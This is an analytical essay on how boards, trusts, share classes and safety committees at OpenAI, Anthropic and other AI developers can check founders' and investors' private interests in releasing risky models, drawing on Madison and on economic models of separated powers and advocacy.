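# Whether counterbalancing boards can constrain the private interests of a few AI developers

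## What private interests are, and who controls an AI company

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Five of them are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, and xAI, which merged into Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Founders, staff and investors gain when these companies build and sell their systems quickly, while much of the harm the systems might do would fall on people who own no shares and have no vote. A government could forbid the risky act, or somebody could find a way to remove the gain. Counterbalancing boards instead leave the gain in place and give people with another interest enough power over the company to stop a decision.

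Suppose one of these companies has finished a new model, and selling access to it would bring in billions of dollars within a year. The company's own testers think the model might help a criminal group shut down hospital computer systems, though they cannot reliably estimate the chance. If that happened, patients would suffer most of the harm, and the company would lose only what lawsuits and bad publicity cost it. Waiting three months for better safeguards would certainly reduce the company's revenue and may let a rival release first. Who has the power to delay the release, and why would they want to use it when nearly everyone at the company owns part of it?

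*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, an internal group of staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its prospectus does not make clear who would make that decision there. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board. Control of an AI company therefore depends a good deal on who can overrule or replace its chief executive, a power that normally belongs to the board.

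### What directors owe, and to whom

A board of directors is a small group that oversees a company without running it day to day. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest commitments. In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share.

Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to look after someone else's interests with care and without serving their own. In an ordinary corporation they owe it to the shareholders, who can enforce it by voting directors out or suing them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter on how companies shed their social commitments under market pressure, explains that the duty changes with the organisation's legal form. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duty to the charity's purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI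 incorporated its nonprofit, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

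This only partly answers the hospital case, because Delaware law does not set how much weight directors must give each interest. Courts apply the business judgment rule to the balancing, which means that they do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A director can therefore defend a vote either to hold the model back or to release it. The patients cannot sue over the balance. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of them can. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, which an investment fund could easily hold.

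Scholars cited in *Amoral Drift* go further and call the PBC form nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary companies who take outsiders into account. The duty does, however, remain when control changes hands. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow its public benefit provisions if someone indifferent to its mission obtained the shares that elect most of the board. But a PBC allows its directors to show restraint and rarely compels them to, so whether they do depends on who they are, and therefore on who elects them.

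### How share classes separate votes from money

A company doesn't have to give every share one vote. It can issue several classes of share that carry the same claim on its profits but different numbers of votes, and founders commonly use this to sell most of the company while keeping control of it. The practice has become more common. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

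Anthropic has separated voting power from a claim on profits about as far as it can. Its seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no claim on profits. A majority of the founders directs that share, so any four of them can decide the vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Amazon and Google hold "Class N" stock, which has full economic rights and almost no votes. Members of the public buy "Class A" shares, which have one vote each and together make up 49.9% of the vote, however many exist.

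Defenders of such structures, including Meta's board, argue that founders who cannot lose a vote can plan for the long term. Ritter's figures give this argument some support, since technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. But how well the owners do has little bearing on whether the hospitals do well.

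Outside investors sometimes press for caution rather than speed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recalls that activist shareholders spent years trying to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings. Meta pushed back, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. A share structure that protects founders from greedy investors protects them equally from investors with safety concerns, even when the founders are careless.

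### The private interests

A private interest is what a company's founders, investors, staff or partners gain from its decisions in money, control or status, apart from the effect on everyone else. It isn't necessarily shameful, and it often aligns with the public interest. For example, a company whose model shut down hospitals would lose customers. Problems arise when private and public interests conflict.

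Founders have money at stake. Each of Anthropic's seven founders held roughly 240 million Class A shares before the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and put about 3.4 million up for sale. At the $83 offer price given in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), each founder's remaining stake is worth nearly $20 billion, before the cost of exercising the options included in it. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charitable causes. That still leaves each of them about $4 billion, and a founder who plans to donate the other $16 billion also has a reason to want the share price to rise.

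The pledge does not cover control of the company. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. Anthropic justifies this control in its prospectus by saying that these seven people are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, but one would also expect people about to keep control of a company worth more than a trillion dollars to believe this.

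Investors want returns, and the more they pay for their shares, the more the company must earn to provide them. A Reuters report carried by KSL put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, which makes sense only if the company keeps growing very fast. OpenAI has also started towards a public listing. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, reported its first filing in June.

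AI companies pay employees partly in stock, so employees are investors too. Anthropic's finance chief, who joined in April 2024, holds options on more than nine million shares. *Amoral Drift* coins the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits, and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders but left this group unconstrained. Staff with rare skills can also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Directors can have financial interests as well. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who is Anthropic's lead independent director, holds only about 9,400 shares, but a charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million worth.

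The suppliers of computing power have more complicated interests. Broadcom sells Anthropic equipment, offers it financing to help pay for the equipment, and in November bought about $1 billion of its stock, so it stands to gain from Anthropic's growth in three ways. Google, which runs a rival laboratory, bought about $10 billion of stock in the same offering. SpaceX, which owns another rival, had a contract to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, not far short of SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Few of these partners have votes that matter, but their contracts give them influence, because a company will listen to a supplier it needs to train its next model.

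The wish to be first is harder to put a monetary value on. Cihon, Schuett and Baum observed in a 2021 survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, that companies push one another in pursuit of market share and reputation. A founder who thinks AI is dangerous and believes his own company is the most careful one can conclude that everybody is safer if it stays ahead. A charitable pledge does not remove that motive, and the founder may not recognise it as a private interest.

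None of these interests determines every decision. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and chose not to build image and video generators. The second example is weaker evidence because Anthropic wrote in its filing that it wanted the computing power for "research and safety priorities", and research can mean building more capable models sooner.

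### Removing an interest and checking it

James Madison addressed a general version of this problem in Federalist No. 10, a 1787 essay defending the proposed United States Constitution. His subject was faction, by which he meant a group of citizens whose common passion or interest sets them against the rights of others or the good of the whole community. He thought one could either remove the causes of faction or control its effects. Removing the causes would mean abolishing the liberty that lets factions form, which he thought worse than faction itself, or giving all citizens the same opinions and interests, which he thought impossible while people held different kinds and amounts of property. So he turned to controlling the effects. He also remarked that nobody may judge his own case, because his interest would bias his judgment, and that legislators nonetheless do something close to this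 whenever they vote on debts or taxes. A chief executive who rules on the safety of his own company's product is in much the same position.

Applied to an AI company, removing the interest means arranging things so that nobody who decides stands to gain: no equity, a cap on profits, ownership by a charity or the state. Checking it means accepting that the people in charge will want to release the model and making sure that somebody else can stop them. That somebody has to be an opposing interest, a person or body that gains from restraint or loses from harm and has some power over the company. (How one interest might be set against another is the subject of a different essay, Federalist No. 51.)

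OpenAI has moved from the first method towards the second. It began as a nonprofit funded by donations, with no shareholders. When it needed more capital than donors would give, it created for-profit subsidiaries and sold stakes in them, capping investors' profits at up to one hundred times what they put in. This still left investors with a large private interest. *Amoral Drift* calculates that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, could have made $1.3 trillion before reaching the cap. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a PBC under the control of its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The cost of computing made it hard for OpenAI to keep private interests out, though one company's history cannot show that removing them always fails.

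In practice the two methods mix. The Anthropic founders' pledge removes part of an interest. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the directors, is a check, but it works only because Anthropic set it up so that the trustees have no financial stake. An overseer (anyone with a duty to check the company's decisions) who owned a large block of shares would want what the founders want. Removing a trustee's private interest in release doesn't give the trustee a reason to oppose it, and the trustee may have nothing to gain from a dispute with the company.

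### Who holds the votes

The table describes the five companies as of December 2026. A guardian is a director or trustee whom investors did not choose and who may put the company's mission above investors' profit.

| Company | Who holds final voting control | Through what | Guardians? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Power to appoint and remove every director; 26% of the equity | Yes |
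| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for the board majority; the seven founders for most other votes | The trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' one share carries 50.1% of general votes | Yes |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together | A little over half of the votes, mostly from shares with ten votes each | No |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | More than 61% of the votes on 14% of the economic interest | No |
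| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | 85.1% of the votes before the company's 2026 listing; his share class elects a majority of the board | No |

The Meta figures come from a proposal in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) by a shareholder who wants to abolish the arrangement. Another shareholder's proposal in the same document puts Zuckerberg at 60%. Musk's percentage will have changed when SpaceX sold new shares, but his control did not depend on the exact number. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that he would still be able to control the outcome of shareholder votes after the sale.

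Meta's chairman and chief executive is the shareholder who elects its directors. Meta might still object to the "No" in its row, because it counts eleven of its twelve directors as independent and describes the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, as an "appropriate counterbalance to our Chairman and CEO". Independence in this sense concerns a director's ties to the company, and a director who meets that standard still depends on the chief executive's votes for his seat. Voting rights remain unequal, although the proposal's sponsor says that 88% of outside shareholders voted in 2025 to equalize them.

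Alphabet's case is a little different. Its founders, Page and Brin, sit on the board, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), while Sundar Pichai runs the company. The founders could overrule him about a dangerous model, but they lack an opposing interest because they are among the people who would gain most from its release.

Stock exchange rules do not ensure independent oversight where a company lacks it. Nasdaq lets a "controlled company", one in which a single holder can elect most of the board, skip some safeguards, including a nominating committee of independent directors. SpaceX qualifies because Musk can elect most of its board, and Anthropic because its trust can. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that helps choose directors.

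## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's overseers can and cannot do

Of the five companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic let people whom investors did not choose pick a majority of the directors. At OpenAI a charity picks them, and at Anthropic a trust does so through a special share. OpenAI's arrangement dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring. Anthropic's took its present form when the company completed its public offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Picking directors does not directly stop a particular model, and the two companies differ considerably in how an overseer could use that power to stop one.

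### The Foundation's hold over OpenAI

The attorneys general got involved because OpenAI's first plan would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California pressed OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control, and each obtained commitments in exchange for not objecting.

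The California Attorney General (2025) recorded these commitments in a memorandum of understanding, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute over it. Under the memorandum, the OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of stock in the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, but both attorneys general describe only the appointment power as "sole", so someone else may be able to remove them too. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

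The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it sells itself or its main assets, rewrites its mission, changes its governance guidelines, or creates new stock that votes on directors. Without the rule on new stock, the company could issue enough new voting shares to outvote the Foundation. The rule exempts one existing class, which the company may issue to pay for acquisitions.

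These powers last as long as the Foundation keeps its special stock, and the Foundation's board decides whether to keep it. Under these terms, OpenAI's investors cannot vote to end the Foundation's control, but the Foundation's directors could give it up.

Who those directors are therefore matters, and many of them may also sit on the board they oversee. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of its safety committee, did not also serve on the company's board. The memorandum's wording suggests that the chair was the only separate director at the start. That year ended in late October 2026. The agreements put no other limit on the overlap, so a Foundation board of eight could share six members with the company's board and still comply.

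A person on both boards can approve something as a company director and then review it as a Foundation director. The memorandum's remedy is annual training from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on the duties such people owe to each board. A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, though the board itself decides who counts as independent.

### A duty to consider only the mission

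Directors of a public benefit corporation can normally weigh shareholders' financial interests against other interests. On questions of safety and security, however, OpenAI's charter lets its directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, according to the memorandum from the California Attorney General. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity.

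The model from the previous section might help criminals shut down hospital computers. An OpenAI director who voted to release it because a three-month delay would hurt shareholders would breach the charter. But he could vote for release on other grounds. If he thinks OpenAI is more careful than its rivals, he can argue that humanity is better off when OpenAI releases such a model first. He can also argue that the revenue will pay for research the mission needs. He might even believe both arguments, and an outsider would find it very hard to establish whether the money had influenced him.

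The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", which the memorandum does not define. A flaw that exposes hospitals to attack is plainly such an issue. But shortening testing by two weeks to meet a launch date could count as either a safety matter or a commercial one, and the memorandum does not specify who decides which it is.

Still, this duty is stricter than Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, its directors owe the usual balancing duty. A director could openly count what a delay would cost shareholders as a reason to release the hospital model.

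### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more direct power over a model than any other overseer of either company. It can require safeguards and halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", in the words of both agreements. The thresholds are the levels of danger at which OpenAI's rules call for more protection. Managers therefore cannot overrule a halt by showing that the model passed its tests.

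The committee belongs to the Foundation. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Only the chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The first chair under the agreements was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor.

The agreements mention halting a release, but not halting a training run or stopping employees from using an unreleased model. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, and one could read "mitigation measures" broadly enough to cover both steps. If OpenAI's managers opposed either step, the committee would have to rely on that reading.

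The chair has fairly good access to information. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. But this gives him no more information than the directors have. If managers never brought a worrying test result to the board, his right to see the board's papers would not help him learn of it.

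The memorandum also requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access, free of charge, to research, models and employees when the Foundation needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could presumably use this access to have its own experts test the hospital model. But the access is for the Foundation's work in general, and the memorandum does not mention the committee or set a deadline that would fit a launch schedule.

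### What the attorneys general would hear about

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction of the Foundation's rights over directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. He can hire experts to examine the proposal and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation. The Foundation must also give him advance notice of any material change in the SSC's authority. Delaware obtained a looser promise of advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

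The memorandum gives California's attorney general three weeks' notice of these changes but no express right to forbid any of them. He keeps his existing powers over charities and could go to court, and the notice gives him time to prepare.

None of the listed events concerns a particular model. If the committee and the chief executive disagreed over the hospital model, OpenAI would not have to notify either state unless the disagreement led to a change in someone's powers. The California office might hear of it at one of its regular meetings, for which senior company staff must be available quarterly and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. These requirements help in tracking how the organisation develops over several years, but a release decision may take only a few days.

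The agreement could change. California and OpenAI can end the memorandum if both consent in writing. One man interviewed by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general for modifications if its structure got in the way of a public listing.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic put its controls into its shares. The previous section described the founders' 50.1% vote and the stock held by Amazon and Google. The full set looks like this:

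| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Electing and removing four of seven directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, one vote per share, 49.9% in total | Full |
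| N | Mostly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Full |

Investors paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion Class A shares in the offering, but they cannot elect a single director if the founders vote together against them. Before the offering, holders of preferred stock, the kind that investors buy in private funding rounds, elected one director of their own (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops, 2026). A general vote now fills every seat that the trust does not, and the founders control general votes.

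When a business partner sells its Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the stock generally becomes Class A, which the buyer can vote. This doesn't threaten the founders, because the new votes count within the 49.9% that all Class A holders share.

Class E gives employees votes but no money. They receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Class E ends when Class F does.

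Class F ends once enough of the founders have left. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026), the board will then divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms, a structure companies have used to slow hostile takeovers. In thezvi's reading, the trust will effectively run Anthropic from that point, but until then it shares power with the founders.

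### The trust and its directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In January 2026, the trust announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had joined (Anthropic, 2026). The current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who leads a global health organisation.

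This way of choosing trustees keeps the founders and investors out, at least formally. It also means that nobody outside the trust can replace a weak trustee, and that a trustee who irritates the others may be gone within a year. The trust agreement may contain further rules about selection, but loops notes that Anthropic had not published it by 7 October 2026. Anthropic had also not published a "Voting Agreement" to which the trust appears to be a party, and which may require the trust to choose directors in a certain way.

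The trust has the right to fill four of the board's seven authorised seats, so it loses its majority if one of those four is empty. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. According to loops, the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October, which left three directors appointed by the trust and three others. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive broke ties, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

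So with one seat empty, the deciding vote passed from the trust's directors to Dario Amodei. The new certificate Anthropic planned for the offering may treat ties differently. The prospectus also states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, which suggests there are exceptions, and thezvi warns that one of the four seats is "trickier" than the others. The trust's directors need the fourth seat for a majority, so any condition on it would matter more than its share of the board suggests.

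According to loops, Anthropic's trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. OpenAI's Foundation can refuse to approve a sale, whereas Anthropic's trust would have to persuade its directors to vote against one.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Narasimhan holds one of the trust's seats, and loops infers by elimination that Liddell does too. Their committee is part of the company's own board, whereas the SSC belongs to a separate organisation with a contractual right to stop the company.

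The two companies also differ in who can hold their overseers to their duty. The attorneys general can sue if OpenAI's Foundation neglects its charitable purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a 2023 account in which Anthropic, and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, may enforce the trust. If the trustees were too timid, those entitled to enforce the trust would include parties that benefited.

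### Who can end the trust's powers

Anthropic's trustees can lose their powers without their consent. Lawyers who had worked on the trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders, meaning some fraction well above half, could amend the trust and its powers. They called this a failsafe that protected stockholders against the trustees. The required fraction would rise over time, because the company would need to commit itself more firmly as its technology grew more powerful. In June 2026 Fortune summarised a paper that gave much the same account, in which a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust.

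The company's certificate of incorporation appeared to contradict this. When loops examined the version in force before the offering, it contained no provision that let shareholders override the trust. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. The certificate probably protected the trust's share, while the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, set out how the trust itself could be dissolved.

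When the prospectus appeared, thezvi read it as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The new share classes fit that reading. Class F gives the founders slightly more than half of the general vote, and Class E gives employees a vote on limited matters that has no obvious purpose in ordinary business. The Standard's account of the filing also confirms that Anthropic has planned for Class T stock to disappear, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

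There is therefore good evidence that an override exists and that the trustees cannot veto it. The exact vote required is unclear. Thezvi gives no fraction in his summary, and Anthropic does not say on the prospectus's cover which matters Class E votes on. It is also unclear whether the two groups vote separately, so that each could block the other, or whether their votes are added together.

The difference affects who could override the trust. Suppose an override needed two-thirds of all votes on general matters (an invented figure). The founders would start with 50.1% and need about another 17 points. Outside investors could never succeed without the founders, since all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9%. If employees had to approve separately, the founders would need their agreement, and employees worried about safety could protect the trust. Employees would have much less say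 if their votes were simply added to the founders' total.

Under either arrangement, the override no longer looks like the failsafe for investors that the lawyers described in 2023, because the people who could use it are those who run the company and work there. At OpenAI, no equivalent group can abolish the Foundation's control, although the Foundation's directors, many of whom may also be company directors, can give it up.

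### Halting a release, step by step

Suppose the hospital model belongs to OpenAI. An internal staff group tests it and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman or someone he designates then makes the first decision and approves the release.

The SSC can now overrule him without the agreement of the company's directors, even though the model is below OpenAI's own danger thresholds. The directors could also stop the release, because a chief executive answers to the board that appoints him. If they refused, the Foundation could replace them, but that would be slow, and the launch is planned for Thursday.

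If the committee halts the model, neither Altman nor the investors can reverse the decision, and the contract binds the company's board. An appeal would have to go to the Foundation's board, which created the committee. A board can ordinarily change a committee's members or take back its powers, and the promise to notify California of changes in the committee's authority implies that this board can. California's memorandum does not require notice of a change in membership, but the broader promise to Delaware might cover it if the change were significant enough.

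Because the boards overlap, a director could approve the release at the company, see the committee block it, and then vote at the Foundation to replace the committee's members. He would owe a duty to the mission throughout, and an attorney general could sue him for breaching that duty. To win, the attorney general would have to show more than a disagreement about the risk.

In this dispute, the company's board could dismiss Altman for pressing ahead with the model. The Foundation could remove company directors for supporting him, or committee members for halting the model. The Foundation has no shareholders who could remove its own directors, and the memorandum gives neither state the power to replace them.

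Now suppose the model belongs to Anthropic. Its staff test it too, but the prospectus doesn't make clear who first decides whether to release it. Kevin Frazier observes that no explicit rule makes management defer to the board. This matters more at Anthropic because it has no separate committee with a contractual right to refuse a release. If management wants to go ahead, somebody has to bring the matter to the board and win a vote to stop it.

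When every seat is filled, the trust's directors have four votes and the founders' directors have three, so if the founders' directors all favour release, a halt requires all four of the trust's directors to agree. The model can be released if even one of those four finds the evidence too uncertain or thinks the founders know best. If one of the trust's seats is empty, the vote can be tied at three each, and under the rules in force in October the chief executive would decide. If the board voted to halt the release, it could enforce its decision by dismissing him.

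NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot itself dismiss Dario Amodei. It can elect and remove directors. To stop a release that its own directors had approved, the trust would have to learn of the problem, replace one or more of them with people who took a different view, and then wait for the new board to vote. Anthropic could well have released the model by then. The new board could order Anthropic to withdraw access, which would limit further harm but not undo an attack that had already happened.

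Removing directors over one decision would also be drastic, and the trustees would know that the founders might respond. The founders cannot replace the trust's directors in an ordinary vote, but if thezvi is right, they could join with employees to overrule the trust itself. Nobody at OpenAI with a comparable financial stake can do the same to the SSC, whose members need to worry only about the Foundation's board.

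Financial Express reports that each "continuing" founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and Class F ends after enough founders have gone. If a dismissed founder no longer counts as continuing, the board could weaken the group that can overrule the trust by dismissing several founders. The founders would presumably expect this and could try to use the override first, so the outcome might depend on which side assembled its votes sooner.

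### Powers, limits and open terms

The table covers the two companies' overseers as well as Anthropic's founders, because of their part in the override.

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do | Unpublished or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove the company's directors; refuse a sale or a change of mission | Avoid overlap with the company's board, beyond a minimum of two separate directors | Whether anyone else can remove a company director |
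| OpenAI's SSC | Require safeguards; halt a release that the company's thresholds allow | Stop the Foundation's board from changing its members or powers | The contract behind its approval right, which OpenAI must give to California but need not publish; whether it can halt training |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Receive notice of major changes in control or governance; sue over a breach of the nonprofit's duties | Approve or forbid a particular release under the agreements | Which changes Delaware considers significant |
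| Anthropic's LTBT | Elect and remove four of seven directors | Dismiss the chief executive itself; veto its own abolition | The trust agreement and Voting Agreement, both unpublished on 7 October 2026; any condition on the fourth seat |
| Anthropic's board | Overrule or dismiss the chief executive by majority vote | Remove the trustees | Who first decides on a release; whether the safety and risk committee can halt one; how the new certificate treats ties |
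| Anthropic's founders | Elect the other three directors; overrule the trust together with employees, on thezvi's reading | Replace the trust's directors in an ordinary vote | The vote needed for an override, and how employees' votes count towards it |

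## The case for setting interests against each other

Anthropic's trustees can replace four directors, and OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. Neither power has any effect until someone uses it, probably against colleagues and at great cost to the company. People who favour balancing would rather design these offices so that an ordinary, fairly selfish person would use the powers than depend on finding brave overseers.

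### Ambition against ambition

The classic argument comes from Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), which explains how the proposed American constitution would stop one branch of government from taking over the others. Madison thought that written limits would fail by themselves and that the members of each branch also needed the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist. A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's work becomes less important, so he defends the Senate for much the same reasons that he wanted to join it. His self-interest therefore benefits the public even if he doesn't care about the public.

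Members of one branch should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another. They also should not control one another's pay, because an official whose salary another branch can cut is independent only in name. Madison made an exception for judges, whose work requires unusual qualifications. He thought another branch could safely appoint them because they hold their posts permanently and soon stop feeling dependent on whoever chose them.

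Madison also doubted that a veto would be enough to protect a weak branch. On ordinary occasions its holder might lack the firmness to use it, and in a crisis he might abuse it. OpenAI's safety committee has something close to a veto over releases, but it might approve many routine launches because none seemed worth contesting. Madison suggested giving the weaker branch allies inside the stronger one. At an AI company, those allies might be safety staff who can take concerns to the committee without asking their managers.

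Suppose that hospitals elected one of the directors who must approve the release of the model that might help criminals shut down hospitals. She would oppose a dangerous release to protect the hospitals and to keep her seat, even if she were no better a person than the chief executive.

### Two bodies that must agree

In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) considered politicians who can abuse their power and voters whose main defence is to vote them out. The economists concluded that separating powers helps the public if the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and both must agree on policy.

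In a simplified version, a single politician controls a budget B and values staying in office at R. If he takes the whole budget, he gets B and loses the next election. If he takes only a smaller amount r and the voters keep him, he gets r + R. He will restrain himself only if r + R is at least B, so the voters have to tolerate a loss of B − R. With a budget of 100 and an office worth 40, they lose 60 and receive 40 in public services.

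Now suppose that a legislature sets the budget and the executive can spend only what it approves. The legislators want to be re-elected, and they receive none of the money the executive takes, so they have no reason to approve 100. If they approve 50, the voters have to tolerate a loss of only 10 and still receive 40 in services.

This works only if the legislators' interests differ from the executive's and both must consent. If the legislators received a share of the takings, they would go back to approving 100. If either side could draw on the treasury alone, each would hurry to take money before the other did. The working-paper version, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), calls this a "common pool" problem and warns that separating powers could then hurt the voters.

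In an AI company, r corresponds to the extra danger that managers impose on other people to earn more. An overseer with stock options would often accept that danger for the same reason. A company in which two product teams could each release a model without the other's consent might be more dangerous than one with a single boss, because each team would get the credit for its own launch while the whole company shared the blame for an accident.

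Someone outside both bodies must also be able to reward or punish them, as voters do in the model. The hospital's patients cannot vote out Sam Altman or an Anthropic trustee. Madison considered dependence on the people the main control on government, and rivalry between its branches an additional precaution. An AI company that copied the rivalry without the electorate would lack that main control.

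### Why two advocates find more than one investigator

An overseer also needs to know about the danger. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that two people who each gather evidence for one side can be a better source than a neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the argument in *Sequential Advocacy* in a form applicable to the hospital model.

Suppose the company has given the model to fifty trial customers and must now release it widely, withdraw it, or continue the trial. There may be evidence for a wide release, perhaps that hospitals can use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses, and there may be evidence for withdrawal. If there is evidence for both, or for neither, the sensible choice is to continue the trial.

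The company hires an investigator who cares only about his pay. A contract cannot easily reward him for good evidence, because a court would struggle to judge its quality, so his bonus depends on the decision. Once he has found strong evidence for release, he gains nothing by finding equally strong evidence against it. The two would cancel out, and the company would continue the trial as if he had done no work.

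Suppose each search costs the investigator K and finds evidence with probability x, and he earns a bonus w if the company changes course in either direction. He must choose his searches before seeing any results. The second search earns him the bonus if it succeeds and the first fails, which has probability x(1 − x), and loses him the bonus if both succeed, which has probability x². The second search is therefore worth x(1 − 2x)w to him, and he will do it only if that is at least K.

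With two advocates, each searches for evidence on one side and receives a bonus w only if the decision goes his way. This happens when he finds evidence, which has probability x, and the other advocate doesn't, so his expected bonus from searching is x(1 − x)w.

In an invented example, each search costs $10,000 and has a 0.4 chance of success. The single investigator needs a bonus of $125,000 to search both sides, and he can expect to earn $60,000 for $20,000 worth of work. Each advocate needs a bonus of about $41,700 and can expect to earn $10,000, so the company can expect to pay the two of them $20,000 in total. If the chance of success were 0.5 or higher, no bonus would persuade the single investigator to do both searches. Paying him when the trial continues wouldn't help either, because he could collect that money by doing nothing.

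A tester who cared about the patients would look for both kinds of evidence without this arrangement. Dewatripont and Tirole, like Madison, ask how to get good work from people who lack such motives.

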